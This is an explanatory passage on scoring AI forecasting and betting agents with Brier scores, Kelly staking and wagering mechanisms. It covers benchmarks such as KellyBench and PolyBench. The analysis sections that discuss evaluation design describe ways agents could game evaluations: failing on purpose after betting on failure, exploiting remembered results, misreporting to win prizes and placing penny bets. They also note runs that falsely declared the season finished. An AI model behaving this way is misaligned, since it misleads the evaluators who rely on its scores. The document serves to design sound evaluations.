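In a simpler case, all 100 events have a 50% chance, and a perfect forecaster's Brier scores add up to exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, which gives them roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among dozens of such contestants, at least one is very likely to do so.

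Comparisons between two contestants are much more reliable. In the same model, a forecaster who is typically wrong by 10 points beats one who is typically wrong by 15 about three quarters of the time. The paradox also weakens when no forecaster is close to perfect. If the errors range from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters are more likely to win, though by less than one might expect.

Aldous's model assumes that contestants make independent errors, which he admits is unrealistic. People who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction, so one of them is less likely to win by luck. This probably applies even more to AI agents, since in Metaculus's survey after the spring tournament, all ten of the best-placed agents whose makers replied used a recent version of GPT-5. There is also evidence that good results can last. Aldous quotes research in which superforecasters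 stayed accurate for two more years after being selected.

Prizes for the top few places make matters worse, because contestants can improve their chances of winning one by taking risks. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported honestly and 17.3% of the time when it deliberately distorted two of its forecasts. Adding more questions reduces the incentive to distort. Another remedy is to award prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores.

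An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck by picking the winners on one set of questions and measuring them on another. When Metaculus compared AI agents with professionals, it chose the ten best agents using only questions the professionals had not answered, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts on the 99 questions they shared. The professionals finished 1.25 points per question ahead, with a 95% interval from 2.4 points behind to 4.9 points ahead. The intervals for the ten agents overlapped so much that Metaculus could not clearly separate any of them.

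## Scoring stakes with the Kelly criterion

An agent that bets on its forecasts chooses a stake as well as a probability, and it can lose most of its money on good bets if it stakes too much on each one. Log growth scores both choices. It is the average change per bet in the logarithm of the agent's bankroll, which is all the money the agent can stake.

### The Kelly fraction

Suppose a winning bet earns r dollars of profit for every dollar staked, and a losing bet loses the stake. If the agent stakes a fraction f of its bankroll, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + rf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. With a probability p of winning, the expected log growth is

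p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope, pr/(1 + rf) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), equals zero. Solving for f gives the Kelly fraction:

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r

The numerator is the edge, the expected profit per dollar staked, so the agent should stake a fraction of its bankroll equal to its edge divided by the odds. If the edge is zero or negative, it should stake nothing.

For a bet with a 60% chance of winning at even odds, r is 1, the edge is 20 cents on the dollar and the Kelly fraction is 20%. The table compares that stake with others. Its last column assumes the agent wins exactly 60 of 100 bets, in any order.

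| Stake | Average return per bet | Log growth per bet | $1,000 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2% | +0.015 | $4,500 |
| 20% | +4% | +0.020 | $7,490 |
| 40% | +8% | −0.002 | $783 |
| 50% | +10% | −0.034 | $33 |
| 100% | +20% | minus infinity | $0 |

An agent that wrongly believes its chance of winning is 75% will stake 50% of its bankroll. It gains 10% a bet on average, but a typical run of 100 bets takes it from $1,000 to $33. A win adds half the bankroll and a loss removes half, so a win and a loss together leave 75% of it. The average final bankroll over all possible runs of 100 bets is still about $13.8 million, because a few extremely lucky runs end with enormous sums.

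In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) derived the rule for a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, but makes ruin certain if the betting never stops. Kelly instead maximised the expected logarithm of wealth, because the logarithms of successive gains and losses add up, so their average converges over many bets. He did not intend the logarithm as a theory of what money is worth. In an endless series of bets, a gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will eventually get ahead of one who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

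### Log growth as a log score

On a prediction market, the price of a $1 contract can serve as the market's probability of the event, q. The Kelly fraction for an agent that believes p is then (p − q)/(1 − q). As Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show, this stake multiplies the bankroll by

- p/q if the event happens
- (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't

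An agent that thinks the price is too high buys the opposite contract, at 1 − q, and the same two multipliers apply. Taking logarithms gives

change in log bankroll = agent's log score − market's log score

For example, if an agent believes an event is 60% likely and the market price is 50%, then when the event happens the agent scores ln 0.6 = −0.511 and the market scores ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is 0.182, which is ln 1.2, and the agent's 20% stake multiplies its bankroll by the same 1.2.

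This equation holds for every outcome, not just on average, as long as the agent's stakes follow its beliefs and it settles each bet before placing the next. Kelly scoring is therefore a proper score measured against a price. The market's log score doesn't depend on what the agent reports, so the agent does best by reporting its real belief. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) expresses the expected growth as the market's distance from the truth minus the agent's, so an agent makes money in the long run only if its probabilities are closer to the truth than the prices are.

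An agent that declines to bet scores zero, the same as if it had forecast the market price. An agent that trusts its own probabilities therefore has no reason to avoid uncertain questions, as long as the evaluator sums the scores instead of averaging them over the bets placed. The same is true of Metaculus's summed scores.

Agent F in the previous section had a better average Brier score than agent E, although E's forecasts were perfect and F's were 10 points too high. If the crowd's forecasts had been market prices and both agents had used Kelly stakes, E's expected total log growth would have been +1.86 and F's −1.70. An agent that never bet would have scored zero, worse than E but better than F.

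When two agents bet on all the same questions at the same prices, the price cancels out of the comparison, and they rank in the same order as they would by log score. The price matters when they bet on different questions, because it adjusts for how predictable each question was. This adjustment is imperfect because some markets are easier to beat than others.

Suppose a bookmaker's margin raises the price of the contracts for and against an event to 52 cents each. An agent that puts the event's probability between 48% and 52% shouldn't bet on either side, so the evaluator can't tell which probability in that range it believes. The evaluator can remove the margin from the prices before computing the score if the aim is to measure forecasting, but must keep it to measure whether the agent would have made money.

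The evaluator can calculate the stakes from the agent's stated probabilities or let the agent choose them. KellyBench, in which agents bet their way through a football season, lets the agent choose. Its reward after each day of matches is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial bankroll. This total measures forecasting and staking together, but asking for a probability with every bet would let the evaluator score them separately. Suppose an agent correctly gives a bet at even odds a 60% chance of winning but stakes half its bankroll. Its expected reward is −0.034 a bet, whereas the Kelly stake would give +0.020, so bad staking lowers its expected reward by 0.054 a bet.

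### Betting less than the Kelly fraction

The Kelly formula treats p as known, but an agent has only an estimate. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, work out what errors cost on bets near even odds. If the price is wrong by d and the agent's probability is wrong by e, log growth is about

2(d² − e²)

The agent therefore loses money once its error is larger than the market's. If the true probability is 60% and the market price is 50%, an agent that believes 70% roughly breaks even, and one that believes 75% loses money. Near even odds, the formula also implies that log growth is about twice the amount by which the agent's expected Brier score is lower than the market's, because a forecast's expected Brier score exceeds the lowest possible one by its squared error.

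Many bettors protect themselves by staking a fixed share of the Kelly fraction, which is called fractional Kelly. Under half Kelly, the agent that believes 75% would stake 25% of its bankroll instead of 50%, which raises its log growth from −0.034 to +0.019. An agent that correctly believes 60% would stake 10% instead of 20% and lose only about a quarter of its growth. Grady and colleagues note that Bill Benter, who ran a large computer-based betting operation on Hong Kong horse races, used fractional Kelly for this protection.

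Beygelzimer and colleagues give another justification for fractional Kelly. Staking half the Kelly fraction is the same as staking the full Kelly fraction for a belief halfway between the agent's own and the market price. For the agent that believes 75%, with a price of 50%, that halfway belief is 62.5%. Fractional Kelly therefore makes sense if the market price reflects information that the agent doesn't have.

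It is harder to say how far the agent should reduce its stake, because it doesn't know how wrong the market is. By the formula above, half Kelly is best if the agent's errors average out to zero and are typically as large as the market's. The smaller the agent's errors are relative to the market's, the more it should stake. Aldous and Bruss examined whether bettors who know their typical error can gain by allowing for it, and in a preliminary study found it difficult to improve on the full stake.

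An evaluator who computes stakes from an agent's stated probabilities should use full Kelly, because half Kelly rewards exaggeration. At a price of 50%, the full Kelly stake for an agent that believes 60% is 20% of its bankroll, but under half Kelly the agent has to state 70% to get that stake. If the agent has doubts, it can move its own forecast towards the price.

### When the less accurate forecast makes more money

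Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, describe Prophet Arena, a benchmark that scores language models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. They report both Brier scores and betting profits, and argue that the two measure different things. In their example, an event has a 60% chance of happening and the market price is 50%. One forecaster says 45% and the other says 90%. The 45% forecast is closer to the true probability and has the better expected Brier score (0.2625 against 0.33, where lower is better). But because 45% is below the market price, that forecaster bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average. The forecaster who says 90% bets on the event and gains 10 cents per contract on average.

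This result depends on flat stakes, which are the same size whatever the agent's confidence. With Kelly stakes, the forecaster who says 45% puts 10% of the bankroll on "no", and the one who says 90% puts 80% on "yes".

| | Says 45% | Says 90% | Says 50%, the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.2625 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Expected profit per contract, flat stakes | −$0.10 | +$0.10 | no bet |
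| Expected log growth, Kelly stakes | −0.025 | −0.291 | 0 |

Both forecasters now lose, because the price is closer to the truth than either forecast is. The less accurate forecaster loses more than ten times as much as the other. The Kelly and Brier rankings are the same.

With flat stakes, more accurate forecasts don't always earn more, because profit depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls and on how wrong the price is. At a price of 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same bet, so an agent has no reason to report its exact belief. Flat stakes are therefore a reasonable test of whether an agent can find mispriced contracts, but a poor test of its probabilities. Prophet Arena's own profit measure puts $1 on every market. In its published results, GPT-4o came 16th of 24 entries on Brier score and second on profit, although profits varied so much that second place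 may have been luck.

The penalised task scores discussed earlier are also flat-stake bets, with the confidence target as the price. At a target of 75%, a contract that pays $1 if the agent succeeds costs 75 cents, so the agent gains 25 cents or loses 75. This is the same ratio as earning 1 point for a success and losing 3 for a failure. These scores test whether the agent was right to attempt a task, but don't distinguish between 76% and 99% confidence.

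Yang and colleagues also show how to move between the two rules by varying the agent's risk aversion, which determines how it divides $1 per market between "yes" and "no" contracts. A risk-neutral agent spends the whole dollar on the side it thinks is underpriced. An agent with logarithmic utility spends p on "yes" and 1 − p on "no", where p is its probability of "yes", whatever the price. This gives the same result as a Kelly stake, because a pair of opposite contracts pays the same amount whatever happens and so works like money held back.

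Brier scores and Kelly betting can also rank agents differently, especially when one is certain. Yang and colleagues compare two forecasters who each bet on events priced at 50%. One always says 0% or 100% and is occasionally wrong. The other says 67% three quarters of the time and 0% otherwise, and is perfectly calibrated. If the extreme forecaster is wrong 1% of the time, its Brier score is 0.01, better than the other's 0.17. But under the Kelly criterion it stakes its whole bankroll on every bet, so its first mistake bankrupts it, while the calibrated forecaster's money grows.

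A forecaster deserves the penalty for false certainty, but the penalty can hide much of the forecaster's skill. If the evaluator limited all forecasts to between 1% and 99%, the extreme forecaster's log growth would be about +0.64 per bet, roughly three times the calibrated forecaster's. An evaluator who uses Kelly stakes should therefore announce probability limits in advance, as Metaculus does for log scores.

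### Stakes as a sign of confidence

If agents stake more when they are surer, their stakes can show which of their answers to trust. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested this in a small pilot. Six language models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, and three other models predicted whether each answer would be correct. In half the runs, the predicting models only said yes or no. In the other half, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins of a fictional currency on each prediction, at even odds. They started with a million coins and were told to finish with as many as possible.

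| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The largest bets were right 168 times out of 170. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Todasco concludes that the stakes helped mainly by making the models' confidence visible.

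The signal is weaker than the top bets suggest, because they made up only 3% of the total. Over all 5,400 bets, the four size bands have an AUROC of about 0.62. The stakes also don't convert into probabilities. At even odds, the Kelly stake for a single bet with a 74% chance of winning is 48% of the bankroll, but the models had 150 bets to place in each round and could not stake more than they owned.

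Part of the pattern may arise because accuracy and bankrolls both grew over the four rounds. The models learned the results after each round, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first to 87% in the last. Their average bankroll grew from 1 million to 4.3 million coins before the final round, so they could place much larger bets as their predictions improved. An evaluator should record each stake as a share of the bankroll and compare bets from the same round. The pilot also compared stakes only with plain yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show that a stake provides more information than asking for a probability.

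When every question is offered at even odds, a larger stake means the agent is surer of its answer, but at market prices it means the agent disagrees more with the market. An agent that is 99% sure of something priced at 99 cents should bet nothing, so a zero stake there doesn't mean the agent is unsure.

### Wagers between agents

Many questions have no market price, but an evaluator can let the agents set one by betting against each other. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if all the agents use Kelly stakes, the price that balances their bets is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their money. If three agents with equal bankrolls put the probability of an event at 90%, 60% and 30%, the price is 60%. If the event happens, their shares of the total money become one half, one third and one sixth, so the most accurate agent has more influence on the next price. The market's total log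 score can fall short of the best agent's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that agent's initial share of the money. With ten agents that start with equal bankrolls, the limit is 2.3 points, however many questions there are.

Wagering mechanisms are simpler, because nobody has to find a price. Each agent submits a forecast and a wager, and its payout depends on how its score compares with the others'. In an established version, the payout is

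wager × (own score − average score of all agents, weighted by their wagers)

The payouts add up to zero, so the organiser can't lose money. However, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) point out in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that an agent does best to wager as much as possible if it expects to beat the average, and nothing if it doesn't. The wager then shows only whether the agent expects to beat the average. An agent that changes its mind after seeing other forecasts may also gain by misreporting its belief.

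Luo and colleagues propose a new payout for language models, which they call WALLA:

wager × (own score − others' score − c × wager)

Because of the constant c, each extra unit wagered takes more off the payout than the one before. If an agent expects to beat the others by A, its expected payout is highest at a wager of A/(2c), or at zero if A is negative. With c set to 0.01, an agent that expects a lead of 0.10 should wager 5, and one that expects 0.20 should wager 10. The wager now shows how large a lead the agent expects. The agent also does best by reporting its real belief, whatever the others do, because its forecast and wager don't affect the score it has to beat.

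There are two ways to calculate the others' score. Averaging their scores lets an agent guarantee a profit with a small wager on a forecast between theirs, much like the free gain from copying a crowd. Scoring their combined forecast removes that profit, but then an agent may earn more when a rival improves. Under either method, the payouts no longer add up to zero, and the organiser may have to cover a loss. With scores between 0 and 1 and c at 0.01, the loss is at most 25 points per question, however many agents take part. The loss matters for a service that pays in money, but hardly at all for an evaluation that awards points.

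The experiments used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their forecasts stayed fixed while a small additional network learned to choose wagers from past payouts. Forecasts weighted by these wagers were about as accurate as those from methods with central access to the models' internal data. One test used questions on which extra information should make a forecaster less certain, so the best-informed model could look the least confident. Weighting forecasts by confidence would favour the wrong model in this case, a problem that wagers based on expected lead can avoid.

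The main limitation for an evaluator is that the results depend on who else takes part. An excellent agent among equally good rivals should wager nothing and will earn nothing, so payouts from different groups of agents are not comparable.

### When log growth is the wrong score

Paul Samuelson argued for decades against treating log growth as a goal for everyone. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), first published in 1979, he concedes that someone who maximises log growth will almost certainly finish ahead over enough bets, but he still prefers to follow personal tastes for risk. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing* (Ziemba, 2016) sets out his objections in more detail. Maximising expected log wealth is best only for people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, and a Kelly bettor can still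 lose a lot of money over any number of good bets.

Ziemba accepts both points and illustrates the second with a simulation. A bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% edge and correctly estimated odds. The simulation ran 1,000 times.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Worst result | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that finished above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
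| Runs that finished above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The choice of column is a matter of taste. Ziemba defends Kelly staking as valuable in many applications, provided investors understand its risks and reduce their stakes to limit them. Other risk measures lead to very different advice. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides average log growth by its variability and concludes that a bettor with a 60% chance at even odds should not bet at all.

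Full Kelly staking may also need a very large number of bets to pull ahead of other strategies, as *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* argues in the case of risky bets. If each bet pays even odds and has a 60% chance of winning, an agent that stakes the full Kelly fraction needs roughly 1,050 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead of one that stakes half that fraction.

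Samuelson's objection matters less when the evaluator computes the stakes from the agent's forecasts. Log growth is then a difference between two log scores, which makes it a sound measure of forecasting regardless of attitudes to risk. The objection applies in full when the agent chooses its own stakes, because a cautious agent may be doing exactly what its user wants and still score below the maximum. The evaluator should tell the agent what to maximise, and report the median result and the share of runs that lost money alongside log growth.

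Another difficulty is that nobody quotes odds on most agent tasks, such as fixing a software fault. The evaluator can set odds from a reference forecast, such as the average success rate of other agents on the same task. If the odds instead imply a 50% chance of success on every task, agents can profit just by recognizing the easy ones. The agent should be allowed to bet only on its own success, since otherwise it could profit by betting on failure and then failing on purpose.

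Finally, log growth assumes that the agent can reinvest its winnings. Kelly gives the example of a gambler who may bet one dollar a week and may not reinvest. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected profit every week. People seem to make a similar adjustment. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people chose much like log maximisers when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and much like maximisers of average profit when gains and losses added up.

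An agent that gets a new budget for each task, regardless of earlier results, is like the gambler with one dollar a week. Its evaluator should score it by average profit per task, counting declined tasks as zero. Log growth is the right score when losses on one bet reduce what the agent can stake on the next.

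## Running a betting evaluation and telling skill from luck

An agent's log growth depends on luck, its forecasts, its stakes and the code that places its bets. Over a few hundred bets, luck can easily outweigh the other three. KellyBench, the football-betting benchmark mentioned earlier, shows how these four factors mix in practice.

### One season, one matchday at a time

General Reasoning, a London start-up, released KellyBench in April 2026. The benchmark replays the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, which had 380 matches. The agent starts with £220, which Grady and colleagues scale up to £100,000 when they report results. It gets match records from 1993 onwards and player statistics from 2008 onwards, and it can write and run code but has no internet access. Each of the 120 matchdays follows the same steps:

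1. The agent sees the day's matches and the bookmakers' odds.
2. It builds or updates a forecasting model, if it wants to.
3. It bets on any of five outcomes in each match: a home win, a draw, an away win, more than 2.5 goals, or fewer than 2.5 goals. It must place at least one bet.
4. The software settles the bets. The agent's reward is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll.
5. The agent receives the results and the new player statistics.

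The bookmaker's margin is about 5.3%, so the probabilities implied by the odds on a home win, a draw and an away win add up to about 105.3%. A bettor who knows nothing therefore loses about 5 pence per pound staked, on average.

On the first matchday of one run by Claude Opus 4.6, Burnley, a newly promoted team, played at home to Manchester City, the champions. The odds on Burnley were 8.0, so a £1 bet would return £8, which implies a 12.5% chance of winning. The agent's model put the chance at 40.1%. At that probability, the full Kelly stake was 32% of the bankroll, or £69. The agent staked a quarter of that, £17, and placed two smaller bets on a draw and on fewer than 2.5 goals. City won 3–0, and the agent lost all three bets, £28 in total.

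### What the five models earned

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models five times. Every model lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended in bankruptcy.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Log loss above the market's | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 | 26.5% |
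| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 | 12.7% |

These models date from early 2026, so their losses are weak evidence of what the newest agents could earn, and the benchmark's design matters more here than its ranking of the models.

Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. On the bets they placed, all five models forecast less accurately than the bookmakers' odds. The previous section showed that an agent staking the full Kelly fraction loses, on average, as much log wealth per bet as its log score falls short of the market's. A shortfall of 0.016 per bet over GPT-5.4's average of 115 bets would have cost it roughly 84% of its bankroll, even before the bookmaker's margin. It lost only 8% because its stakes were much smaller. An evaluator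 who looked only at returns might have concluded that GPT-5.4 nearly matched the market.

The log loss covers only the matches the agent chose to bet on. Agents bet where they disagree with the odds, which is where they are most likely to be wrong. To measure forecasting itself, the evaluator should ask for a probability on every match.

### Judging the method instead of the result

Because one season's profit is noisy, Grady and colleagues also graded how the agents worked. They consulted people with experience at quantitative betting funds and wrote a rubric with 45 criteria, worth 52 points. For example, an agent gets no points for ignoring the Kelly criterion, one for full Kelly stakes and two for fractional Kelly. It gets another point for treating newly promoted teams differently, because their old results are weak evidence of how they will do in a stronger league.

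Runs with higher rubric scores tended to lose less. About 55% of the runs that scored 5 points or fewer went bankrupt, against about 8% of those that scored 11 to 18. The link is partly built in, because some criteria reward careful staking, which prevents bankruptcy. In a separate test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the rubric at the start. Its score rose to 55%, and its average return over three runs was −0.7%.

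A rubric is a useful second measure, but it can reward elaborate methods that don't work. The most sophisticated strategy in the five GPT-5.4 runs switched between four betting rules based on their past returns. That run lost 32.9%, the worst result of the five.

To find out whether anyone could beat these odds, the researchers also had a person with two years' experience of football modelling spend a week on the task. This person made 5.1% and scored 73.1% on the rubric. But they placed only 39 bets, and by their own model's probabilities, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money. All three profitable AI runs also made more than the human did. The evidence that the human had the better method therefore comes more from the rubric score than from the returns.

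### Staking code that never ran

Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion in its reasoning, but in 9 of the 25 runs the agent used no principled rule for its stakes. In 7 runs, the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when betting.

In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function, then repeatedly sent malformed commands. One of these put 98% of its remaining bankroll on Burnley against Luton. Gemini 3.1 Pro's profitable run used a Kelly formula but calculated every stake as if it had £200, so its bets didn't grow with its bankroll. In 8 runs, the agent declared the season finished while matches remained, and one Kimi run did so 39 times.

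All of these errors affect log growth, and a reader who sees only the final bankroll could mistake a formatting problem for bad judgment. For every bet, an evaluator should record the agent's probability, the stake its own rule recommends, and the stake it actually placed. Replaying the season with the recommended stakes would then show how much money the faulty code cost the agent.

Grady and colleagues also found that runs in which the agent kept updating its methods lost 11.1% on average, while runs in which it never did so lost 70.0%. Updating may not explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 updated more than the other models and may have lost less for other reasons. Comparing runs by the same model would be a fairer test, but each model had only five runs, so the groups would be tiny.

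### Average returns and average log growth

KellyBench rewards log growth but reports average returns as its main results, and the two measures can rank agents differently. For example, one Gemini 3.1 Pro run finished with 134% of its starting bankroll, another with 36%, and three with nothing. The average is 34%, and almost four fifths of it came from the first run. Kimi K2.5's average is much lower, but only two of its runs went bankrupt.

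Average log growth can't rank GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 against each other, because each went bankrupt in at least one run. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one bankruptcy makes a model's average minus infinity, whatever happens in its other runs. All three therefore tie for last place.

The usual fix is to set a floor and count any bankroll below it as equal to the floor. The table shows average log growth per run for three possible floors. Values closer to zero are better.

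| Floor, as a share of the starting bankroll | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.53 | −2.00 |
| 1% | −2.91 | −2.92 |
| 0.1% | −4.29 | −3.84 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of Kimi K2.5 with a floor of 10%, level with it at 1%, and behind it at 0.1%. An evaluator who chose the floor after seeing the results could therefore choose the winner. The evaluator should announce the floor before the first bet and base it on a real limit, such as the loss at which the user would shut the agent down. The report should also give the number of bankruptcies and the median run.

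The choice between average return and average log growth matters less for models that never go bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11% on average, and its average log growth corresponds to a loss of about 14%. GPT-5.4 does better on both measures.

The betting rule creates another problem because it accepts penny bets. An agent could place 120 of them, lose at most £1.20 and beat every model's average.

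### When the agent may know the results

The training data of all five models runs past the end of the 2023–24 season. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but it still followed its statistical model, as instructed. Grady and colleagues had told the agents to bet by fixed rules and warned that they would ban any agent that didn't.

The researchers found no sign that agents exploited what they remembered, and argue that models which lose this much money are probably not cheating. That argument is reasonable for these results, but it wouldn't apply to a model that made a profit, because the model could have either forecast the season or remembered it.

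Even a vague memory of the season could help a model. The season averaged 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and had 82 draws instead of the usual 97 or so. A model that vaguely remembered a high-scoring season might build a forecasting rule that favoured goals and avoided draws. An auditor would find it hard to tell that rule from one built without such a memory.

The reliable way to prevent a model from betting on results it remembers is to use matches played after its training data ends. Grady and colleagues plan a live version once models start to do well. Until then, an evaluator can compare an agent's results on seasons before and after its training cutoff. If the agent profits only on seasons before the cutoff, it is probably remembering the results.

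### Same forecasts, different stakes

An evaluator can measure the effect of staking by replaying one set of forecasts under several betting rules. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with archived decisions by Raven-Agent, the paper's own trading agent for Polymarket. The rules used the same forecasts and prices, and differed only in which trades they made and how much they staked.

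| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the market price | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% | 0.329 |
| The same trades, stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% | 0.329 |
| $10 where the gap exceeds 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% | 0.302 |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's filters | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% | 0.258 |
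| The same filtered trades, quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% | 0.258 |

Stakes proportional to the gap did worst because many of the agent's largest disagreements with the market were its largest mistakes. In one archived decision, Raven-Agent estimated an 82% chance that crude oil would not reach $100 a barrel by the end of the month, while the market price implied 34.6%. The full Kelly stake would be 72.5% of the bankroll. Raven-Agent's filters reject trades for reasons such as stale prices, low confidence, thin trading or too much money already at risk on one event.

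Filtering lowered the Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.329 to 0.258 by removing the worst forecasts from the average, without changing any forecast. Declining hard tasks raises a success rate on attempted tasks in the same way. Even 0.258 is slightly worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always forecasting 50%. An agent can profit from such forecasts if the market prices are even less accurate, but the forecasts' low accuracy is a reason to suspect that any profit came from luck.

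Wang and colleagues conclude that selection and risk limits make informed staking work. The replay fits that explanation but doesn't isolate it, because it didn't test proportional stakes on the 42 filtered trades or quarter-Kelly stakes on all 58. Quarter-Kelly staking also uses a different formula and different limits on each trade from proportional staking, which may account for some of the improvement. The filters alone moved the return from −10.7% to −4.7%, a difference well within the range of chance.

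The sample is also very small. The +15.9% return stayed positive when the researchers removed any single trade, so one lucky bet doesn't explain it, though several might. When they added 90 trades from an earlier deployment, the combined return with $10 on each trade was +5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. The intervals treat every trade as independent, but one piece of news can decide several trades at once, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

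Replaying stored forecasts is still worth copying because it takes almost no compute and separates forecasting from staking far better than another full run of the agent would. The evaluator should choose the staking rules before the events resolve, to avoid favoring whichever rule happened to win.

### Live markets and recorded ones

A major advantage of live trading over a replay is that nobody knows the outcomes yet. In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues had six models trade with real money. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi over 57 days. On Polymarket, they lost 1.1% on average over the last four weeks. That average includes a model that made no trades and so finished ahead of the five that did. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled Kalshi positions were on the weather, so the Kalshi ranking mostly reflects weather forecasting. The ranking also changed over time.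 Grok 4.20 led after the first 34 days but finished second. It was up 15.5% in early February, then lost 9% in one afternoon when several related positions settled against it.

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) used simulated trades instead of live ones to get a much larger sample. It recorded Polymarket prices, offers to trade and news over one week in February 2026, collected 36,165 predictions from seven models, and simulated purchases at the recorded offers. Two models made a profit: MiMo-V2-Flash earned 17.6% and Gemini-3-Flash 6.2%. The other five lost between 9.2% and 25.2%. For the two winners, the average return per trade was only 0.02 and 0.01 times its standard deviation. Profits that small relative to their variation would need about 10,000 and 40,000 independent trades to be two standard errors above zero, and each model had only about 5,100 markets to choose from. GPT-OSS-120B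 had a ratio of −0.22, so its loss would need only about 80 independent trades to be two standard errors below zero. PolyBench also leaves skipped markets out of its scores, so its returns should be reported with coverage figures.

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) has the most detailed trading rules and the smallest sample. It replays four Kalshi events from January 2026, with trading fees and queues for unfilled orders. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, lost 2.77%, an agent that traded at random lost 0.13%, and a simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average made 1.67%. The random agent lost less than the language model mainly because it bought 83 contracts and the model bought 2,077. Per contract, the random agent lost slightly more, about 6 cents against 5. The simple rule made 96% of its profit on one event, a set of contracts on the price of Bitcoin.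 Arora and Malpani acknowledge that four events are too few for broad conclusions.

Replays let an evaluator run every agent on identical prices as often as needed, but the evaluator has to assume which trades would have gone through. Zhang and colleagues report that exchanges often rejected their agents' live orders because nobody was offering the other side. In PolyBench, larger purchases used up the cheapest offers, and the returns of both winning models fell sharply as the maximum stake approached $1,000 a trade. A replay that lets agents buy any amount at the displayed price will overstate what they could earn.

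### How many bets it takes

The number of bets an evaluation needs follows from the average and the spread of the results. For a Kelly bettor with probability p of winning at even odds, the log of the bankroll changes by ln(2p) after a win and by ln(2(1 − p)) after a loss. This gives

average = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)) × ln(p/(1 − p))

After n independent bets, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by √n. The average is therefore two standard errors above zero when

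n = (2 × standard deviation ÷ average)²

At p = 60%, the average is 0.0201 and the standard deviation is 0.199, so n is about 390. For small edges, n is close to 4/(p − 0.5)², so halving the distance between p and 50% quadruples the number of bets.

| Chance of winning | Kelly stake | Bets for log growth to be two standard errors above zero | Bets for flat-stake profit to be two standard errors above zero | Typical bets to multiply the bankroll by 20 |
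|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 390 | 96 | 150 |
| 55% | 10% | 1,600 | 400 | 600 |
| 52% | 4% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 3,700 |

An agent with a true win rate of 60% has only about an even chance of passing the test after 390 bets, because its observed win rate is about as likely to fall below 60% as above it. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs about twice as many bets.

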